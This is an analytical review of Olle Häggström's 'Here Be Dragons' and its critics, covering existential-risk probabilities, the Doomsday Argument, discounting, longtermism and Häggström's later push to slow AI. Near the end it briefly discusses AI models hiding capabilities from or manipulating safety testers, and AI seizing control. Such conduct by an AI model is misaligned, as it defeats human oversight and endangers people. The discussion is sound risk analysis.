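Häggström argues that decision-makers need probabilities (pp. 161–163). Bergström objects that decision theorists also have rules for choosing without them. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is of little use here, because extinction is a possible outcome of nearly every option, including doing nothing.

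We can estimate some risks from past frequencies. Häggström puts the risk from asteroids, which have hit the Earth before, at one or two in 10,000 per century (p. 188). But, as Sandberg notes, our species can end only once, so a method that defines probability as a long-run frequency is hard to apply. Häggström turns to Bayesian reasoning and distinguishes two forms (p. 165). An ideal Bayesian would have a probability for every hypothesis and update all of them perfectly, which no human can do. A practical Bayesian uses rough probabilities and revises them as well as time and information allow.

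The weakness of this approach is that the answer depends heavily on the starting probability. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if a disaster is coming as if it is not. Someone who began by giving the disaster a probability of one in ten should raise it to 53 per cent, while someone who began with one in a thousand should raise it only to 1 per cent.

Karlsson argues on Debunking Denialism that the starting probability of imminent doom should be extremely low, because every past prediction of the end of the world has failed. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to count a prediction that had come true. People who look back will find only failed predictions, however dangerous their world is. Karlsson is right, though, that Häggström has to justify whatever starting probability he uses.

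Häggström also recommends allowing for the chance that experts' argument contains a mistake when they call a disaster practically impossible, a method due to Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg (pp. 187–188). Suppose physicists put the risk of a particle accelerator creating a black hole that swallows the Earth at one in a billion. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that their argument is wrong, and a one in 1,000 chance that the accelerator is deadly in that case, the possible mistake adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. Karlsson replies on Debunking Denialism that we can equally ask how likely the critics are to be wrong about the experts. That is true, but such doubts do not bring the figure back to one in a billion.

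### The Doomsday Argument and the silent sky

Häggström does not accept every alarming calculation. The Doomsday Argument (p. 171) is an attempt to predict the end of humanity from birth order alone. Number all humans in the order of their birth, from 1 to *N*, where *N* is the total number who will ever live. A person picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of not being among the first 5 per cent. So if your own number is *n*, it seems 95 per cent certain that

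*n* > *N*/20, and therefore *N* < 20*n*.

If 60 billion people have been born so far, *N* is below 1.2 trillion. With a little over a hundred million births a year, humanity has roughly 10,000 years left.

Häggström's main objection is that nobody has picked you at random from everyone who will ever live (p. 174). Once *n* stands for a particular person alive today, nothing in the inequality is random, and the 95 per cent no longer applies. A conventional significance test on *N* has the same defect. If *N* is in fact enormous, everyone alive now who runs the test will wrongly conclude that it is small.

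The doomsday argument also has a Bayesian version (p. 176). Suppose that *N*, the total number of humans who will ever live, is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. Your chance of having any particular place in the birth order is 1/*N*, so being number 60 billion is a thousand times more likely if *N* is the smaller figure. The probability of an early end then rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Häggström replies that we have no good starting probabilities for *N*, that the calculation ignores all other evidence and that there is more than one way to update. On a well-known alternative, you are also a thousand times more likely to exist at all if *N* is the larger figure, which returns the probability to 50 per cent. The result also depends on who counts as human (p. 181).

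Even Debunking Denialism praises this chapter and disputes only one point. Häggström objects that the argument rules out an infinite *N* without empirical evidence, and Karlsson fairly answers that a model can fail at infinity and still work for ordinary numbers. The objection about random selection defeats the basic version of the argument. It is weaker against the Bayesian version, because Bayesians use probability to express ignorance and need no actual lottery. Against this version Häggström relies on open questions of method, and his conclusion is suitably modest. According to Bergström, he thinks we can ignore the argument for now.

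He is also cautious about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations in such a vast universe. Perhaps hardly any planet gets past some step between being lifeless and having a civilisation visible from afar. If that step is the origin of life, it is behind us and the silence is no cause for worry. If civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after reaching our level, the step is still ahead. We cannot tell which from the silence alone, and Sandberg warns that such arguments are extremely sensitive to prior assumptions. Häggström does favour research on settling other planets as a way to improve humanity's chances (p. 248).

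### How much do future people count?

Even a well-founded probability of disaster in the year 2200 leads to no policy until we decide how much people in 2200 matter. Economists usually discount. If *r* is the yearly discount rate, a benefit of size *V* that arrives in *t* years is worth

*V*/(1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

today. At 3 per cent over 200 years, the benefit shrinks to about 1/369 of its size. If we apply this to lives, saving one person now is worth as much as saving 369 people then. Over 500 years the figure is 2.6 million.

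Bergström considers lowering our own standard of living from good to fairly good so that later and more numerous generations have fairly good lives instead of terrible ones. The case for doing so seems overwhelming unless we discount future people's welfare, in which case it may disappear. According to Bergström, Häggström wavers on discounting (pp. 230–235), opposing it but also calling it unavoidable because the present generation would otherwise have to give up almost everything for its descendants.

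Bergström sympathises and compares this to the question of how much the rich should give to the poor. People answer that question by saying there is a limit to what morality can demand of them, and few say that a starving stranger's life is worth 1/369 of their own. A similar limit would protect the present generation without implying that later people matter less.

Häggström discusses the British philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone (p. 237). Most people would think that losing the first 99 per cent is the greater loss. With eight billion people alive, that means 7.9 billion deaths, against a further 80 million if everyone dies. Parfit thought losing the last 1 per cent was by far the greater loss, because the survivors could have descendants for millions of years. Bergström reports that Häggström seems to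 think we should therefore spend nearly everything we have on preventing extinction, but also resists this conclusion (p. 241).

Bostrom had quantified this idea. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), quotes him as assuming only a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ conscious beings will one day exist, most of them in computer simulations. The expected number is then 10⁵². Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is therefore worth 10³² lives. Bostrom's own result is a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is much too low for these figures but supports the same conclusion.

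Häggström warns against using this arithmetic as a guide to policy. He imagines the head of the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. A president who took "Bostrom's argument to heart" might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

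The example works even with much smaller numbers than Bostrom's. Removing a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people saves 8,000 lives on average, which could never justify killing some 83 million Germans. But if we add 10¹⁴ future lives, a low estimate that Torres takes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, the attack saves 100 million lives on average. One can object that a nuclear attack might start a wider war and so raise the risk of extinction by far more than one in a million. That would give the president a reason to refuse, but the wrong one, because killing 83 million people would be monstrous even if no war followed.

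Torres uses the example against longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. In Current Affairs, Torres argues that leaders who believed in longtermism could excuse almost any atrocity for the sake of a future utopia. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres again praises Häggström's "excellent example" while answering Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Balwit had pointed out that Bostrom was describing what follows for "standard utilitarians" when he ranked existential risk above all other priorities. Torres replies that the target was the view, not Bostrom personally.

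Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, answers that the Germany case is a classic objection to every theory that judges acts only by their consequences. One can care about future generations, he argues, without holding such a theory. He adds that the argument need not rely on tiny probabilities. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent. A reader replied that a donor can only slightly raise the chance of arms control, so the argument still relies on tiny probabilities. In the same discussion, a co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk recalled objecting to how Torres had portrayed Häggström and others.

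Belfield's main point seems right. The example is an argument against maximising expected value with no limit on the means, and Häggström uses it that way too. He never concludes that existential risk is a minor concern, and he still works on it.

Bergström raises the more basic question of how Häggström knows that it would be good for humanity to survive. Häggström does not believe in objective moral truths (p. 228), and according to Bergström he offers no argument for survival. If future generations face war, disease and poverty, it might be better if they never existed. If conscious robots replaced us and were far happier, a hedonist should welcome the change.

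Häggström can answer part of this. Research policy needs shared goals rather than objective values, and most people want humanity to survive. A permanently miserable future would also count as an existential catastrophe, so he wants to prevent that too. But he cannot simply assume that the future will be good, and every calculation that multiplies by 10⁵² depends on that assumption. If the average future life were bad, the same arithmetic would count in favour of extinction.

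### Steering research

Häggström complains that the Swedish Research Council chooses projects on scientific quality alone, which he calls "mad" (p. 7). He writes that ignoring whether research helps to bring about a good future is "negligence bordering on insanity" (p. 8). Debunking Denialism points out that the council also considers originality, the applicants' merits and feasibility. But none of these criteria concerns whether the results will do good or harm, so his complaint still stands. Funders that do reward impact may also fail to consider whether it is good or harmful. Sandberg recalls that when representatives of British funding agencies came to Oxford to present their new impact assessments, they did not answer a question about whether the impact had to be positive.

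Karlsson has two better objections. He says the council would never pay for research into how to exterminate people, whatever its quality. That is surely true, but the hard cases are projects that look respectable, such as sequencing the 1918 influenza virus. He also points out that nobody can predict what basic research will lead to. Space research helped improve medical scanning, for example, while more than 85 per cent of potential treatments fail in early clinical trials. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to steer science, because harmful uses may be as hard to foresee as beneficial ones. It is less serious for work already close to a dangerous application, and a funder could begin there.

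In 2016, Häggström thought that halting progress was not an option and that somebody therefore had to work out where to steer it. He suggested an international body, somewhat like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would summarise what researchers know about the benefits and risks of various technologies and recommend policies.

Parts of this now exist for AI. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are to report every year on the technology's opportunities and risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which first appeared in January 2025 and is backed by some 30 countries. Like the IPCC, both assess evidence and leave policy choices to governments, so they do less than Häggström wanted. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military uses,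 although autonomous weapons were one of the few technologies he considered clearly harmful. Neither the panel nor the report compares AI with biotechnology or nanotechnology, as his proposed body would have.

Häggström's discussion of genetically modified crops (pp. 186–187) comes close to the precautionary principle, on which a new technology is unacceptable until somebody shows that it is safe. Defenders of the crops say that farmers have grown them for almost twenty years, on more than a billion hectares, without any harm from the technology. Häggström replies that this is not enough to rule out a plant that spreads uncontrollably and disrupts ecosystems across a continent. Even if such a disaster had a one-in-seven chance of happening each year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of going twenty years without one. He wants an explanation of why such a disaster is impossible or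 very unlikely.

He then begins one himself, citing evidence that genetic engineering changes plants less than breeding methods that everyone accepts. Debunking Denialism adds that traits such as herbicide tolerance give a plant no advantage in the wild, and that hardly any plant can grow in both tundra and desert. But Karlsson also accuses Häggström of reasoning like Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. If enough future lives are at stake, he says, no evidence of safety could be good enough.

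Häggström avoids this trap by weighing risks against benefits, whereas a strict precautionary principle ignores the benefits. He also notes that "not making a decision is also a decision" (p. 249), so a ban needs a justification too. His precaution is mostly about the burden of proof. When the worst outcome is global and irreversible, a clean record is not enough. Asking plant breeders for a better argument is a small burden, while the attack on Germany would kill millions of people, so he can consistently demand the argument and condemn the attack. The hard cases are those where both the danger and the sacrifices caution requires are large, as with advanced AI. By 2024, Häggström was writing that it might be necessary to slow AI progress.

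## How reviewers judged the book and how its author revised it

Reviewers of *Here Be Dragons* mostly disputed its facts, its philosophical arguments and the likelihood of particular disasters, not its thesis that more progress isn't always better. The sharpest critics thought Häggström took the danger from AI too seriously, but he later decided that he had underestimated it.

### Strangers, friends and colleagues

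The early press reviews were friendly, at least in the passages Häggström selected for his Swedish blog in January 2016. Jonathon Keats of *New Scientist* called the book "an essential provocation". Stephen Cave of the *Financial Times* liked that Häggström does not claim to know how things will turn out. Cave wrote that people need gloomy forecasts as well as glimpses of a solar-powered utopia, because picturing the future better gives them a better chance of steering it. Dominic Lenton of *Engineering and Technology Magazine* expected some readers to dismiss the book as alarmism, and answered that simply asking for more knowledge first leaves the problem to later generations.

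Häggström had not known any of the press reviewers. He said the bloggers and the probabilist David Aldous ranged from good friends to passing acquaintances, and admitted that this may have affected their judgement. Aldous gave the book five stars out of five on Amazon, noting that it does not pretend to be a comprehensive survey and comparing its style to "a kind of erudite blog". Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist at Häggström's own university, criticised some details on the blog The Future of Intelligence and mentioned that Häggström's polemics are sometimes bad-tempered, but welcomed the "metamorphosis" of a percolation theorist into a writer on the future. Hanson, who also knew Häggström, complained about how the book presents his forecasts.

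Sandberg had a larger stake in the book and disclosed part of it, namely that Häggström discusses several of his papers, some critically. Häggström also often cites researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg worked, and calls for much more research of the kind they did. Sandberg recommends the book as an excellent introduction that aims for scope rather than detail, and he values its tools for thinking about the future as much as its list of dangers. His reservation is that nobody may yet have good enough methods for analysing these risks. He points out that otherwise knowledgeable people keep making overconfident and demonstrably wrong claims about them.

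In *Filosofisk tidskrift*, a Swedish philosophy journal, Bergström (2016) called the book well written and thought-provoking. He agrees that technology could destroy us, and thinks it not at all unlikely that people will build something that kills them, such as hydrogen bombs, infectious viruses or automatic missile defences. He has doubts about minds in machines, about superintelligence and about whether Häggström has any argument that humanity ought to survive. He also thinks that the Doomsday Argument does not quite belong in the book, since it is purely mathematical and concerns no particular technology. But including it is useful, because seeing why one bad argument for doom fails prepares readers to judge the others.

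### The ten-part attack

Karlsson and Häggström had fallen out a year before the book appeared, over a psychology journal's ban on p-values, which researchers use to judge whether a result could easily be due to chance. Häggström called the ban "intellectual suicide", whereas Karlsson wanted to replace p-values with confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible sizes for an effect. Häggström argued that if 75 per cent of people in a taste test prefer one cola to another, the result means far more with a thousand tasters than with four, and that we need null hypothesis significance testing (NHST) to tell these cases apart. Karlsson replied that the sample sizes alone are enough. In *Häggström Disrobed on NHST* (Debunking Denialism, 2015), a title that suggests the hostility was mutual, Karlsson complains that Häggström called him an "overaged biology student without any kind of scientific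 merits".

Many of the errors Karlsson found in the book make no difference to its thesis. For example, the book opens with a Yudkowsky story in which the danger is that someone will turn the sun into a supernova. Karlsson points out that the sun has too little mass for this, but concedes that the error is perhaps not crucial. He also asks what else Häggström failed to check if he did not check the history behind his own title. This doubt is a good reason to verify the book's facts, but a weak reason to reject its conclusions.

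Häggström and Karlsson also disagree about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Häggström calls this a close call. Karlsson replies on Debunking Denialism that Petrov had good evidence: the system showed only five missiles, Petrov did not trust it because it was new, and ground radar detected nothing. He adds that we should compare the risk with the background risk of nuclear war from causes such as miscommunication and systematic error. But a false alarm is itself such an error, so the incident is part of the background risk. And the evidence helped only because Petrov weighed it calmly.

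Karlsson comes closest to attacking the thesis when he warns that worrying about mythical dragons may blind us to lions. This could happen, but Häggström did not neglect the lions. He wrote at length about climate change, in pages that Karlsson praises, and engineered pathogens are among his first examples. Karlsson's better point is that decisions that look cautious can leave us less safe, such as suppressing research we would need for vaccines. Anyone who wants to steer science has to answer this objection case by case. The objection is a reason to steer carefully, but Häggström can still be right that some research does more harm than good.

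In his instalment on AI, Karlsson disputes Häggström's worry that workers may fail to adapt if machines take over many industries at once or too quickly (pp. 98–101). He thinks this repeats the mistake of the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. He argues that cheaper goods leave customers with more money to spend on other things, and that growing companies hire more people. A reader objected that people who lose their wages cannot buy even cheap goods. Karlsson later predicted in the comments that the instalment would be by far the weakest in the series because he did not know the field well.

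Karlsson answered that going from one hand-knitted sweater a day to one a second is an 86,400-fold increase, so if machines caused mass unemployment, we would all have lost our jobs long ago. But he granted that he had only questioned how likely mass unemployment was, not refuted it. On Debunking Denialism he wrote that AGI "would be another matter entirely", because one such machine could do many different jobs. This concedes a lot, because AGI is the technology that most concerns Häggström in that chapter.

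Karlsson spent one of the ten parts of his review asking whether the book's positions are pseudoscience, but his final verdict is mild. Debunking Denialism calls it "a decent book", as gripping as a thriller and well worth reading, but too trusting of the writers Häggström admires and too full of factual errors to serve as a review of what is known. Karlsson thinks some parts are better than anything he could have written, and he praises the treatment of climate science, the Chinese room, asteroids and discounting. He found most of the errors in the fields Häggström knows least, so readers can reasonably trust Häggström more on probability than on biology.

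### How Häggström changed his mind

When the book came out, Häggström thought that AI powerful enough to transform society was probably at least decades away, so the issue seemed somewhat abstract to him. He soon gave it more of his time, and in December 2017 he listed three papers on the future of AI that he had finished within six months (Häggström, 2017). From about 2019 he gradually came to expect such AI sooner. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, who was working at OpenAI, and realised that he had to take seriously the possibility that it was only years away.

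In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, the post that launched his English-language blog, Häggström calls the book's chapter on AI "very much out of date". He recommends a February 2025 essay, *Our AI future and the need to stop the bear*, in its place. He thinks parts of the book have aged reasonably well but does not name them.

Häggström also had data, which is better evidence about machines than meeting one worried insider. In his talk *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* (roughly, "AI is humanity's most fateful question"), Häggström (2025) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The length of the tasks AI could complete had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in the spring of 2025, doubling every seven months on average. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about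 35 hours. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend has held up well so far. The trend doesn't show how much faster progress would become if AI took over the research.

In the same talk, Häggström says that the concept of AGI now confuses more than it clarifies, and admits that he helped to overuse it. The concept encourages people to dismiss AI whenever a system fails at something simple. As with his Sokoban example, he thinks a machine could take power without matching us at everything, and doubts it would first have to learn to tie a shoelace.

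He also describes a danger that could arise without an intelligence explosion or a machine with a strange final goal. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted chess in which human players could consult a program. Interest collapsed in the late 2010s, when the humans no longer improved on the program's play. In a recent study of medical diagnosis, doctors who used an AI system did worse than the system alone. If the same happens throughout the economy, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that do not, and people may end up with no say in how society is run. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Objections to the paperclip machine do not apply to it, though laws that require human decisions might slow it down.

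### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the annoyed driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release the AI model GPT-5. Altman also had to weigh a benefit against the chance of a much greater loss, an AI that seizes control of the world and perhaps kills everyone.

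The two cases differ in important ways. The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable figure for AI. The taxi holds four people, whereas a rogue AI could kill eight billion. The driver asks for permission, while Altman has asked hardly anyone. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint. He seems right about the unknown probability and the lack of permission. It is less clear that the larger stakes strengthen the duty, because the possible benefits are larger too. Someone with a serious illness might gain decades of life from advanced AI, while the passengers gain only five minutes.

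How much risk would be acceptable? The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would tolerate for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save us from other disasters. Häggström does not give a number for himself. He warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model, because the risks add up. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be

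0.98ⁿ,

which falls below one half at the 35th release. The risks are probably not independent, since a safe release is some evidence that similar models are safe too, but the warning is sound.

Häggström puts the current risk of extinction from AI "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". He does not derive this estimate, and he accepts that others may contest it. Instead, he argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. In 2016, he made the same demand of defenders of genetically modified crops.

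Häggström no longer bases his argument on future generations. Counting Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people would raise the expected deaths from a one-in-a-million extinction risk from 8,000 to ten billion. Häggström still sees much merit in longtermism but now calls it "an impractical detour", because if AI might kill us and our families by 2030, there is no need to argue about people a million years from now. This partly answers Bergström, since people alive today have reason to avoid being killed even if nobody can prove that humanity's distant future will be good. But the argument now works only if the probability of disaster is fairly high.

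The essay cites *Here Be Dragons* only once, on the problem of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Torres drew on the same discussion for the example of the lunatic in Germany. Both used Häggström's warning about this kind of argument rather than his survey of technologies.

The rest of the essay is mostly about consent and safety testing. Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but no large project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

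He says that the safety tests AI companies run before releasing a model "fundamentally" do not work. OpenAI's first framework, for example, rated each model's abilities in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. He argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation, that a clever model may hide what it can do, and that a highly persuasive one could manipulate its testers. Since the tests work only on models that do not deceive us, he calls them circular and, strictly speaking, useless. This goes too far, because a bad result is still a reason not to release a model, even if a good result may prove little.

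### From steering to braking

*Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026) repeats the central premises of the 2016 book, that machines can become more intelligent than people and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Häggström can now also point to experiments in which AI systems behaved badly despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

His policy demands have changed much more. In 2016 he wanted to steer progress rather than halt it. He now wants an emergency brake on the most powerful AI systems, to give researchers time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make such systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. The new demand is consistent with the book, where he already accepted that we should perhaps avoid some technologies.

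Häggström thinks the leading AI companies should stop building ever more powerful systems, but he does not expect them to do so just because someone asks. Their leaders know the danger. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Häggström suspects they carry on partly because they believe others would build the technology anyway, or do not trust their rivals with it. He therefore calls for "fierce regulation", first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and soon afterwards through binding international agreements.

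He answers the objection that China would carry on by saying that its leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. This answer is incomplete, because two countries can keep racing out of mutual distrust even if neither wants a disaster. He explains the companies' behaviour in much the same way. An agreement would have to give each side a way to check that the other was complying, and he does not work out how.

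In a podcast with Häggström, Adam Cwejman, political editor of the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*, listed the political and commercial obstacles to slowing AI and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström accepted that the obstacles exist, but said it was too early to call them insurmountable when nobody had tried to remove them. Dangerous superintelligence does not exist yet, so people can still choose not to create it. He thinks polls suggest that a silent majority, at least in the West, would support slowing down, and he hopes to mobilise enough of it to press companies and legislators.
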